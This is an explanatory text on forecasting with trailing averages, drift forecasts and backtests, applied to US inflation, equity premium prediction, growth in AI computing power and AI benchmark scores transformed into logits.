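The best window depends on the slope, the noise and the size of any breaks, and forecasters rarely know these in advance. A backtest lets them compare methods without knowing them. The forecaster goes back through the record, makes the forecasts that each method would have made at the time, and scores them against what happened. Economists call this pseudo out-of-sample forecasting. The steps are:

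1. Fix the target and the horizon before looking at any results. "Average inflation over the next four quarters" is precise enough to score.
2. Start at an early date and hide all later data. Choose the window and estimate any coefficients from what remains.
3. Record each method's forecast, move forward one period and repeat. The estimates can come from a rolling window of fixed length or from a recursive window, which always starts at the first observation and keeps growing.
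4. Score all the methods on the same dates. A method that starts later may have missed a crisis that hurt the others.
5. Compare the errors in separate periods as well as over the whole record. A running total of the baseline's squared error minus the rival's is useful here, because it rises whenever the rival is ahead and falls whenever the baseline is.

### How a backtest can mislead

The easiest mistake is to choose a method after seeing the results. *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey by Stock and Watson, describes a constant forecast of 2 percent inflation that beat several standard methods two years ahead between 1995 and 2007. But the researchers who tested it had picked 2 percent in retrospect, and the United States had no official inflation target at the time. Choosing a moving-average window after seeing the results creates the same problem. Suppose ten windows are equally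 accurate, and chance moves each one's measured error by about 10 percent, independently of the others. The best of the ten will then look about 15 percent better than it is. Choosing the window on earlier dates and scoring it on later ones avoids this bias.

Revised data give a backtest information that forecasters did not have at the time. Statistical agencies correct their figures for years, and some inputs are defined in a way that makes them depend on later events. The output gap, for example, is actual output minus an estimated trend, and the estimate changes as new data arrive. Stock and Watson's survey cites work by Orphanides and van Norden, who found that output gaps calculated in hindsight fit inflation well, but that gaps calculated from the data available at the time did not improve on a simple benchmark after 1983.

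Overlapping forecasts make the sample look larger than it is. If a forecaster predicts the average of the next four quarters and repeats this every quarter, neighbouring errors share three of their four quarters. With independent quarterly surprises, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance of the mean error is then 1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times as large as it would be without overlap, so 60 forecasts measure bias only as precisely as 15 non-overlapping ones. Squared errors are less correlated, and if the surprises are normally distributed, 60 forecasts measure the mean squared error about as precisely as 22 non-overlapping ones.

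### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a fair backtest can favour the worse method by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, named after the econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, compares the average difference between two methods' errors with the variation in that difference. For each date, the forecaster subtracts the rival's squared error from the baseline's to get $d_t$, and then calculates

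$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

Suppose the differences on eight dates are 4, –1, 3, 2, –2, 5, 0 and 1. Their mean is 1.5 in the rival's favour, and their standard deviation is 2.45, so the standard error is 2.45/√8 = 0.87 and the ratio of the mean to its standard error is 1.73. With eight observations, this ratio has to exceed about 2.4 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The rival may be better, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

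When forecasts overlap, the standard error has to include the covariances $\gamma_k$ between differences $k$ periods apart:

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{\gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_{h-1})}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of forecasts and $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences. *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007) describes a version with a further correction for short samples. This correction reduces the ratio by about 6 percent for 60 forecasts made four periods ahead.

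The usual significance thresholds fail when the competing forecast is the baseline plus an extra estimated term, such as an average return plus a coefficient times the dividend yield. If the true coefficient is zero, the two forecasts converge as the data accumulate, and the difference between them has almost no variance. Welch and Goyal therefore set their thresholds by simulating 10,000 histories in which nothing predicted returns.

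### US inflation since 1970

In the modern form of the Phillips curve, inflation rises when unemployment is below some "natural" rate and falls when unemployment is above it. Central banks and private forecasters have long used this relationship. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared forecasts based on it with a forecast that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year, which is a trailing average of the last four quarterly rates.

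*The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) describes a test of three kinds of Phillips curve model over 1984 to 1999. The textbook version predicted the change in inflation from unemployment alone. Another added past values of unemployment and inflation, and the most complex used an index of 85 indicators of economic activity. Across 264 combinations of model and inflation measure, the Phillips curve's RMSE ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the four-quarter average, so even the best specifications were barely more accurate than the average. The models were also no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which combine models with judgement, had a ratio of 1.01 over 1984 to 1996.

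Later researchers mostly confirmed the result for those years, but it did not hold for earlier ones. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) repeated the comparison for two periods, using the GDP price index. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts of average inflation over the next four quarters, relative to those of an autoregression, which predicts inflation from its own recent changes.

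| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four-quarter average | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha$ re-estimated from the last ten years | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| *RMSE of the autoregression, percentage points* | *1.89* | *0.62* |

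The four-quarter average had a squared error 21 percent above the Phillips curve's in the first period and 40 percent below it in the second. A single score for 1970–2004, with each period weighted by its number of quarters, puts the Phillips curve about 7 percent ahead, because errors were much larger in the 1970s and dominate the total. A forecaster in 2004 who relied on that score would have chosen the Phillips curve, even though it had been less accurate for two decades.

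Many of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The relative scores for the single-series methods mostly have standard errors between 0.1 and 0.2, and the four-quarter average's score of 0.89 has a standard error of 0.18. Stock and Watson also chose the two fixed smoothing weights, 0.75 and 0.35, using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The version that re-estimates $\alpha$ did not have this advantage and still did fairly well in both periods.

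### Why four quarters worked after 1984

Stock and Watson explain the reversal with a model of inflation as a slowly wandering trend plus temporary noise. Muth showed that exponential smoothing is optimal for this process when the sizes of the trend shocks and the noise are constant, but Stock and Watson let both change over time. The shocks to the trend became much smaller between the two periods, while the temporary noise hardly changed.

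For such a series, the squared error of an $N$-quarter average as an estimate of the current trend is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,\frac{(N-1)(2N-1)}{6N} + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the shocks to the trend and $\sigma_\eta$ that of the noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$N^2 = \frac{3\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

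The next table applies both formulas to Stock and Watson's estimates.

| | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to the trend, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ (percentage points) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Temporary noise, $\sigma_\eta$ (percentage points) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Best smoothing weight, $\alpha$ | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Best trailing window | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
| Extra squared error of a four-quarter average, one year ahead | 26% | 7% |

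Atkeson and Ohanian's four-quarter window was therefore the best length for a trailing average in the years they tested. In the earlier period it reacted too slowly, because most of the movement in inflation was lasting. This matches the backtest, in which the four-quarter average's squared error was 29 percent higher than that of the better-suited smoothing forecast in 1970–1983 and equal to it in 1984–2004.

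The explanation works less well one quarter ahead. The model implies that the four-quarter average's squared error after 1984 should have been only about 4 percent higher than that of the best smoothing forecast, but it was about 36 percent higher. Stock and Watson attribute the average's poor short-range record to a worse match with the optimal weights. However, the smoothing forecast is the same at every horizon, so its weights on past inflation are too. Sampling error may account for some of the gap.

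The shocks to the trend kept shrinking after 1990. By 2004 the best $\alpha$ had fallen to about 0.15, equivalent to a trailing window of about 11 quarters. Stock and Watson therefore called it imprudent to use any fixed rule as a benchmark, even one that was working well. They recommended re-estimating the smoothing weight from the last ten years of data, or using a model in which the size of the shocks varies over time. The ten-year version adapts more slowly, and its accuracy fell relative to the four-quarter average in the late 1980s, when the best weight was changing quickly.

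### The inflation of 2021–2023

The surge in inflation after the pandemic severely tested the past-year rule. The results below use the official consumer price index and forecasts made twelve months ahead.

| Twelve months to | Actual inflation | Forecast | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 5.4% | 0.6% | +4.8 |
| December 2021 | 7.0% | 1.4% | +5.6 |
| June 2022 | 9.1% | 5.4% | +3.7 |
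| December 2022 | 6.5% | 7.0% | –0.5 |
| June 2023 | 3.0% | 9.1% | –6.1 |
| December 2023 | 3.4% | 6.5% | –3.1 |

The forecasts were too low while inflation rose and too high while it fell, as happens after any level shift that later reverses. Their RMSE was 4.4 points, about the same as the 4.3 points from always predicting 2 percent. In 1984–2004, the rule's RMSE for the GDP price index was about 0.6. The errors also depend heavily on the month, and the forecast for calendar year 2022 was almost perfect.

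A longer window would have reacted less to both the rise and the fall. With $\alpha = 0.15$, exponential smoothing still misses about half of a lasting shift after four quarters, but it also carries less of a temporary surge into the next forecast. Nobody could know in late 2021 which effect would matter more. Stock and Watson report that, in a study of 1985–2002, professional and household surveys nearly always beat the best single-series model. The study suggested that professional forecasters notice structural change faster than models do.

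### Stock returns and the historical average

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Between 1872 and 2005 it averaged 4.85 percent a year in the United States, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points. Financial economists have proposed dozens of variables to predict it, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices. Welch and Goyal tested the best-known ones against the average of all past premiums. For each year, they estimated the relationship between the predictor and the premium from earlier data, forecast the next year, and compared the squared errors:

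$$R^2_{\text{out of sample}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE of the predictor's forecasts}}{\text{MSE of the historical average}}$$

A negative value means that the historical average was more accurate. The figures in the table are for annual forecasts and include a small penalty for the number of estimated coefficients.

| Predictor | All forecasts | 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | –2.1% | –15.1% |
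| Earnings–price ratio | –1.8% | –6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | –1.7% | –29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | –1.8% | –18.0% |
| Shares as a proportion of new securities issued | +2.0% | –15.3% |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income, using later data | +16.8% | +7.6% |
| The same, using past data only | –4.3% | –12.4% |

The last two rows show how much using later data can affect a forecast test. The consumption measure combines three series using weights that the original test estimated from the full record. When Welch and Goyal estimated the weights only from data available at each date, the measure's apparent skill disappeared. A regression combining the predictors did much worse than any of them alone, and its RMSE was about 6 percentage points above that of the historical average.

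Much of the predictors' earlier success came from a few years. Welch and Goyal plotted the running difference in squared errors and found that many predictors gained on the historical average during the oil-shock recession of 1973–1975. None of the models did consistently well in the annual tests over the following 30 years. Some variables looked better in forecasts five years ahead. The investment ratio forecast a premium of about zero for 1998–2002, when the historical average implied 31 percent over the five years and the actual figure was –23 percent. But consecutive five-year forecasts share four years, so several of the apparent successes came from the same crash. Welch and Goyal hesitated to endorse the variable on so few independent observations.

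A variable that does predict returns can still forecast worse than the average, because its coefficient has to be estimated. Suppose the variable truly explains a share $R^2$ of the variance $\sigma^2$ of returns. Using it removes about $R^2\sigma^2$ of squared error, but estimating its coefficient from $n$ observations adds about $\sigma^2/n$, so it helps only if $R^2$ is larger than roughly $1/n$. With 20 years of data, the variable has to explain more than about 5 percent of the variance of annual returns, and few of the proposed predictors plausibly do.

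In *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied that no sensible investor would use such regressions without restrictions. In the early 1930s, shares were cheap relative to earnings, but the estimated coefficient had the wrong sign and the regression forecast a negative premium. They set to zero any coefficient whose sign contradicted theory and any negative forecast of the premium. With both restrictions, seven predictors had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of at least 2 percent for annual returns. These were four ratios of company fundamentals to share prices and three measures based on government interest rates.

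An $R^2$ of 2 percent is small but can still be valuable. Suppose an investor holds shares in proportion to the forecast premium divided by its variance. Given the long-run mean and standard deviation above, a predictor with a true $R^2$ of 2 percent would raise the investor's average excess return by about 30 percent, before trading costs. The forecasts would still miss by almost as much as before in any single year.

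Welch and Goyal applied the same restrictions to monthly data and were less impressed. Ten predictors that had been less accurate than the historical average remained so. Only four predictors were significant both in the original regression and out of sample, and their out-of-sample $R^2$ was between 0.15 and 0.30 percent. They also pointed out that ruling out negative forecasts helped because many models predicted low returns in the 1980s and 1990s, when returns were high.

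The two sides also disagreed about what a failed backtest proves. Campbell and Thompson argued in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their paper, that a variable with a real and stable effect is quite likely to predict poorly for long periods. Welch and Goyal answered that estimation error should hurt most early, when data are scarce, but the predictors did well early and badly late. They also simulated a stable relationship of the estimated strength for the book-to-market ratio, and no simulation produced a result as poor as the real one. This suggests that the relationships changed or never existed, at least for the predictors that failed most clearly.

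More data have mostly supported the historical average. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested the 17 original variables and 29 from more recent papers on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest had poor out-of-sample results. A small number still did reasonably well. An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 results, some for the same variable, of which 38 have a negative out-of-sample $R^2$. The share of equity in new issues, one of the few successes in the 2007 annual tests, was negative in both of its annual tests. With 46 variables and a 5 percent test, two or three should pass by luck alone, so the few that did well need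 to be tested on new data before anyone relies on them.

### What the averages were averaging

Inflation is the growth rate of prices, and a stock return is the growth rate of an investment, so averaging past values of either gives a drift forecast of the level. Atkeson and Ohanian's rule is a drift forecast of the logarithm of the price index with $m = 4$. The historical average return is a drift forecast of the investment's value with $m$ equal to the length of the whole record. A trailing average of the price index itself would have lagged behind the index's trend.

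Averaging worked because the growth rates had little trend and a lot of noise. For inflation, that was true only after 1984. Stock returns are so noisy that a much longer window works better, and old data remain useful even if the expected premium has changed somewhat. By the pooling rule for level shifts, someone with 100 years of data from before a shift and 30 from after it should use all 130 unless the premium has changed by more than about 3.7 percentage points, which is three quarters of its long-run average.

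## AI computing power: averages when growth slows

The growth of AI computing power is less noisy than stock returns, but it has changed sharply within a few years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026). An average that includes 2023 therefore forecasts too much growth.

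### Four measures of computing power

"AI compute" can refer to several series that grow at different rates. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it rises if a company trains for longer on the same chips. Chip sales are the computing power added in one quarter (a flow), and installed capacity is the sum of all sales so far (a stock). Agentic inference capacity is an estimate of how many requests from AI agents the installed chips could serve at once.

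The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI (2026) and Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The last column uses the earlier formula for exponential growth, assuming each rate continues.

| Series | Growth per year | Average of the last four quarters, as a share of the value a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest language models | 5× since 2020 | 12% |
| Chip sales per quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 29% |
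| Installed capacity | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 | 28% |
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6× in the year to mid-2026 | 13% |

An average of levels is far too low for all four. A drift forecast avoids this lag only if growth continues at the same rate.

### Chip sales after the 2023 surge

Suppose quarterly sales are 1 at the end of 2022, grow sixfold in 2023, and then grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching 6, 15 and 37.5 at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who averages the two log growth rates at the end of 2024 gets a yearly factor of √(6 × 2.5) ≈ 3.9 and forecasts 58 for the end of 2025. This is 55 percent too high because the average includes the faster growth of 2023. Averaging the factors themselves gives 4.25 and a forecast 70 percent too high. Averaging the last two levels gives 10.5, which is only 28 percent of the actual value because it relies on old levels while sales keep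 growing.

This example uses the 2.5-fold rate from an estimate published in 2026, so it is not a true backtest. A more realistic test uses Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on chips and performance per dollar, which together give the computing power sold. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's newer GB300 rates about 50 percent higher in the performance figures than on the 8-bit measure, so the table below converts its figures to the 8-bit measure.

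| Millions of H100-equivalents sold | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | 2.59 | 2.96 | 3.73 | 4.39 | 13.7 |

Sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, the same ratio as in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The next table shows what simple methods would have predicted for the fourth quarter of 2025 using data through 2024.

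| Method | Forecast (millions) | Share of actual |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last four quarters | 1.26 | 29% |
| Last value | 1.91 | 44% |
| Drift, last four quarters (3.6× a year) | 6.8 | 156% |
| Drift, last seven quarters (4.6× a year) | 8.7 | 199% |
| *Actual* | *4.39* | |

The ranking depends on how the forecaster measures error. Measured as a ratio, the one-year drift forecast's error is the smallest, a factor of 1.6 compared with 2.3 for the last value. Measured in H100-equivalents, those two methods miss by almost the same amount, about 2.5 million, and the seven-quarter drift forecast has the largest error of the four.

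Shortening the window further would not have helped. Sales rose 48 percent in the last quarter of 2024, as Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation of chips. Extrapolating that quarter's growth gives a forecast more than twice the actual figure. New chip generations make growth uneven, so a useful window has to cover more than the start of a generation.

Some of the overshoot comes from a change in which companies the data cover. Epoch AI's records for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin in the first quarter of 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew 2.85-fold over 2024, compared with 3.6-fold for the total. The true growth rate of the whole market was probably between the two. Using the 2.85-fold rate reduces the one-year drift forecast's error from 56 to 24 percent. Before averaging growth rates, a forecaster should check that the same companies are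 in the data at both ends of the window.

### Why installed capacity reacts late

The stock continues to grow faster than sales for some time after sales growth slows. Let $F_t$ be sales in year $t$ and $S_t$ the sum of all sales up to then. The stock grows by the factor

$$\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t} = 1 + \frac{F_{t+1}}{S_t}$$

Suppose sales have grown sixfold every year for a long time and have just reached 6 units a year. Earlier sales add up to 1.2, so the stock is 7.2. If sales growth then drops to 2.5-fold, the next year's sales are 15 and the stock grows by a factor of 3.1, to 22.2. In the following two years it grows by factors of 2.7 and 2.6. The stock's growth approaches 2.5-fold only gradually, even though sales growth dropped to that rate at once.

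With a long record, the stock's growth factor is approximately a weighted average of past growth factors in sales:

$$\frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t} \approx \sum_{i \le t} \frac{F_i}{S_t}\cdot\frac{F_{i+1}}{F_i}$$

Growth in the stock of AI computing power is a weighted average of past sales growth, with each year weighted by its share of the existing stock. For 2025, about three quarters of the weight falls on the 2.7-fold growth in sales from 2024 to 2025, and a fifth on the 3.8-fold growth the year before, so the stock grew about threefold. A trailing average of the stock's growth rates averages the old sales growth a second time, which makes the forecast lag even further.

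Epoch's data follow this pattern. Fourth-quarter sales grew 3.6-fold in 2024 and 2.3-fold in 2025, while the stock grew about 4.1-fold and 3.1-fold. By mid-2026 the stock's yearly growth had fallen to 2.6-fold.

A trailing average can also be too low when growth speeds up. An older Epoch AI estimate put the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power at 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That window included several years before the 2023 surge, so its average was below the growth that followed. In January 2026, Epoch used a window starting in 2022 and estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year instead, a forecast based on the 3.3-fold rate will be 32 percent too high after one year and 130 percent too high after three.

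The headline of Epoch's January estimate described total available capacity (a stock), but Epoch had fitted the trend to quarterly sales (a flow). Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford's *AI Index 2026* gave the same 3.3-fold rate for growth in global computing capacity. Capacity grows at the same rate as sales only after sales have grown steadily for long enough.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips enter use one quarter after sale, about 16 million were running by then, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million were. A constant delay reduces the capacity in operation at any given time without changing a steady growth rate, but a slowdown in sales would reach operating capacity one or two quarters later.

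The safer way to forecast a stock is to forecast sales and add them to the existing total. Any slowdown in sales then lowers the forecast immediately.

### Capacity to run AI agents

Agentic inference capacity grew faster than ordinary computing capacity because newer chips suit the work better. When an AI agent handles a long task, the chip must store a lot of earlier text and read it repeatedly, so memory and the connections between chips matter as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch's index assumes that each request involves about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch's November estimate, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of Nvidia's older H200 by this index. Its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

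Epoch's 90 percent range for the year's growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times, and it expects growth to slow for two reasons. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. And the next hardware change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should raise capacity per chip by about 2.2 times instead of eight.

The first reason is again the stock-and-flow lag. If the mid-2025 stock is 1, the mid-2026 stock is 4.6, so the year's sales added 3.6. If sales keep growing 3.3-fold, the next year's sales add 11.9 and the stock grows 3.6-fold to 16.5. A drift forecast that repeats last year's growth in the stock gives 21.2, which is 28 percent too high. If the weaker gain from the next generation reduces sales growth to 2.5-fold, the stock reaches only 13.6 and the drift forecast is 56 percent too high.

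These figures describe the hardware's theoretical performance. In a check with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half of the index's prediction. This kind of error doesn't change the growth rate if it affects all chips equally, but it would distort the trend if software uses older chips more fully than new ones.

Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had extrapolated inference capacity by another method. It estimated that computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can read their memory) 4.1-fold, and used the slower rate to project capacity for a fixed model up to 2032. If computing power instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as installed capacity did in the year to mid-2026, then after six years it will be a fifth of the projected level.

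### Training compute

The growth rate of training compute has already undergone one large change. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, when deep learning took hold. These rates are equivalent to 1.5-fold and fourfold growth a year. Two years after such a change, a drift forecast with a ten-year window still includes eight years of the slower growth, so its forecast five years ahead is about one fiftieth of the actual value.

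Later estimates are close to the faster rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010 for the most notable models. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year since 2020 covers only the largest language models, so the difference alone does not show that growth has sped up. The 90 percent range for Epoch AI's estimate is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over three years, that range alone compounds to growth of between 64-fold and 216-fold.

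Training compute can grow faster than global chip sales because companies can train for longer and the leading laboratories can take a larger share of the world's chips. Neither can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It estimates that runs will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029, and that longer runs would not make economic sense. If a third of the logarithmic growth disappears, the yearly growth factor falls from 5 to 2.9. A drift forecast based on fivefold growth would then be five times too high after three years. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips, but this would require higher chip production or a larger share of the existing supply.

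### The newest data are the least complete

A drift forecast uses the latest value twice, as the starting level and in the average change, so missing data at the end of the record distort it most. In Epoch's January 2026 table, sales for the fourth quarter of 2025 were 1.55 million H100-equivalents. Epoch marked the Nvidia and Google entries as incomplete because it had based them on financial quarters that ended in late October for Nvidia and early November for Broadcom, Google's chip supplier. In the later data, the total is 4.39 million.

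A forecaster who overlooked the warning would have calculated that sales had fallen 19 percent since the fourth quarter of 2024. The drift forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 would have been about 1.3 million. With the complete figure, the forecast is 10 million, about eight times as high, although the missing data reduced the latest value by a factor of less than three. The simplest remedy is to discard the unfinished quarter and forecast one quarter further ahead from the previous one.

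Even complete quarters are partly estimates. Epoch AI infers most sales from revenue and prices, because chip companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch spreads Nvidia's sales evenly over the months. This spreading smooths the series slightly and can blur the date of a change in growth.

Companies disclose less about training compute. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have risen more than sixfold in those 14 months. Training compute may have grown more slowly, or companies may have trained larger models without publishing enough to estimate their compute. Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025, so the flat record is weak evidence of a slowdown.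 *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which charts the record from Epoch's data, notes that recent months can change as Epoch adds models.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured by electrical power. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI therefore had enough computing power to train much larger models, though it may have used it for research or to serve customers.

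A pause between chip generations can also look like a lasting slowdown. Epoch found some signs that sales growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter. A week after publishing the 2.5-fold estimate, Epoch reported that shipments of Google's TPU chips through Broadcom had doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power.

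### Limits that past growth does not reveal

A trailing average of past growth rates, whatever its window, does not reflect a constraint that has not yet taken effect. One such constraint is the share of the world's chips available to the leading laboratories. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the global total triples. Their share would double in 2.5 years, reach about 80 percent within five, and pass 100 percent in less than six. Before then, either their growth must slow to the global rate or the global rate must rise.

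Spending may limit growth sooner. The large cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch estimates that total AI investment will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Three more years of 70 percent growth would take it to nearly $5 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of these companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They could continue by borrowing or raising money from investors, but the past growth rate is no evidence of how long lenders and investors will agree to provide it.

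Physical supply can also limit growth. Epoch AI identified the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. He does not expect electricity to hold back growth in the United States.

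A forecaster can make such limits explicit by splitting chip sales into spending and performance per dollar. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, has risen about 45 percent a year since 2023. Combined with 70 percent growth in spending, that gives growth of about 2.5 times (1.7 × 1.45), matching the recent growth in chip sales. The match is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and equipment, often well before the chips arrive.

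Spending and performance per dollar can change for different reasons. Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. With spending growth fixed at 70 percent a year, computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year in the first period and 3.4-fold in the second. If performance per dollar keeps rising 45 percent a year but spending growth falls to 20 percent, sales of computing power will grow about 1.7-fold a year. A drift forecast of 2.5-fold annual growth would then be 44 percent too high after one year and about three times the actual figure after three.

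## AI benchmark scores and capability indices

Computing power can keep growing, but a benchmark score stops at 100 percent. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the score is usually the share that a model answers correctly. The best score tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly while nearly every question is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again once only the hardest questions are left. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

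$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where $t_0$ is the date at which the score reaches 50 percent and $k$ sets the speed.

The slope of this curve is $k\,p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50 percent, so a trailing average lags most around that point. A drift forecast is too low below 50 percent, where the slope is increasing, and too high near the ceiling, where the slope is decreasing. The slope changes fastest at scores of about 21 and 79 percent. The table gives one-period-ahead errors in percentage points for $k = 1$, at which the score takes nearly three periods to rise from 20 to 80 percent.

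| Latest score | Next score | Error of a three-period average | Error of drift, $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 27% | +21 | +10 |
| 27% | 50% | +35 | +12 |
| 50% | 73% | +44 | +4 |
| 73% | 88% | +38 | –8 |
| 88% | 95% | +25 | –12 |
| 95% | 98% | +13 | –8 |

The last two drift forecasts are 107 and 106 percent, but no model can score above 100 percent. A damped trend also levels off, but the level it approaches is not based on the 100 percent limit.

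### The logit transform

The usual remedy is to forecast the logit of the score, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 73 percent a logit of 1 and 88 percent a logit of 2. In logits, the logistic curve is a straight line with slope $k$, so a drift forecast made in logits and converted back to a percentage is exact in every row of the table. A trailing average of logits still lags. When the latest score is 50 percent, a three-period average forecasts 27 percent for the next period, but the actual score is 73 percent.

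FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best score rose from about 5 percent at the July 2025 launch to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports intermediate scores of about 75 percent for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June.

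The logit rose from –2.94 to 3.71, or about 0.475 a month. A straight line between those endpoints gives 79 percent in April and 91 percent in June, close to the measured 75 and 88. The next table shows forecasts for September 2026 based on the scores available in April and in June. Both drift forecasts use the slope since the July 2025 launch.

| Forecast for September 2026 | Made in April | Made in June |
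|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores so far | 40% | 56% |
| Last value | 75% | 88% |
| Drift in the score | 114% | 111% |
| Drift in the logit | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| *Actual* | *97.6%* | *97.6%* |

The logit forecast is within about a point of the actual score, but it is easy to come close to a score in the high nineties once a model has reached 88 percent. The dates are also approximate, and Epoch revised the problem set during the period, so the 5 percent score and the later scores may be for different questions. A forecaster in July 2025 had only one score, so had no slope to extend.

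Logits also magnify noise near the ends. On a test of 50 questions, one more correct answer raises the logit by 0.08 at a score of 50 percent and by 0.71 at 96 percent. A perfect score has an infinite logit, so a forecaster has to cap it. Guessing and faulty questions create a different problem, because the real floor may be above zero and the real ceiling below 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both by rescaling the scores before fitting:

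$$p' = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p - \text{guessing rate}}{\text{highest possible score} - \text{guessing rate}}\right)$$

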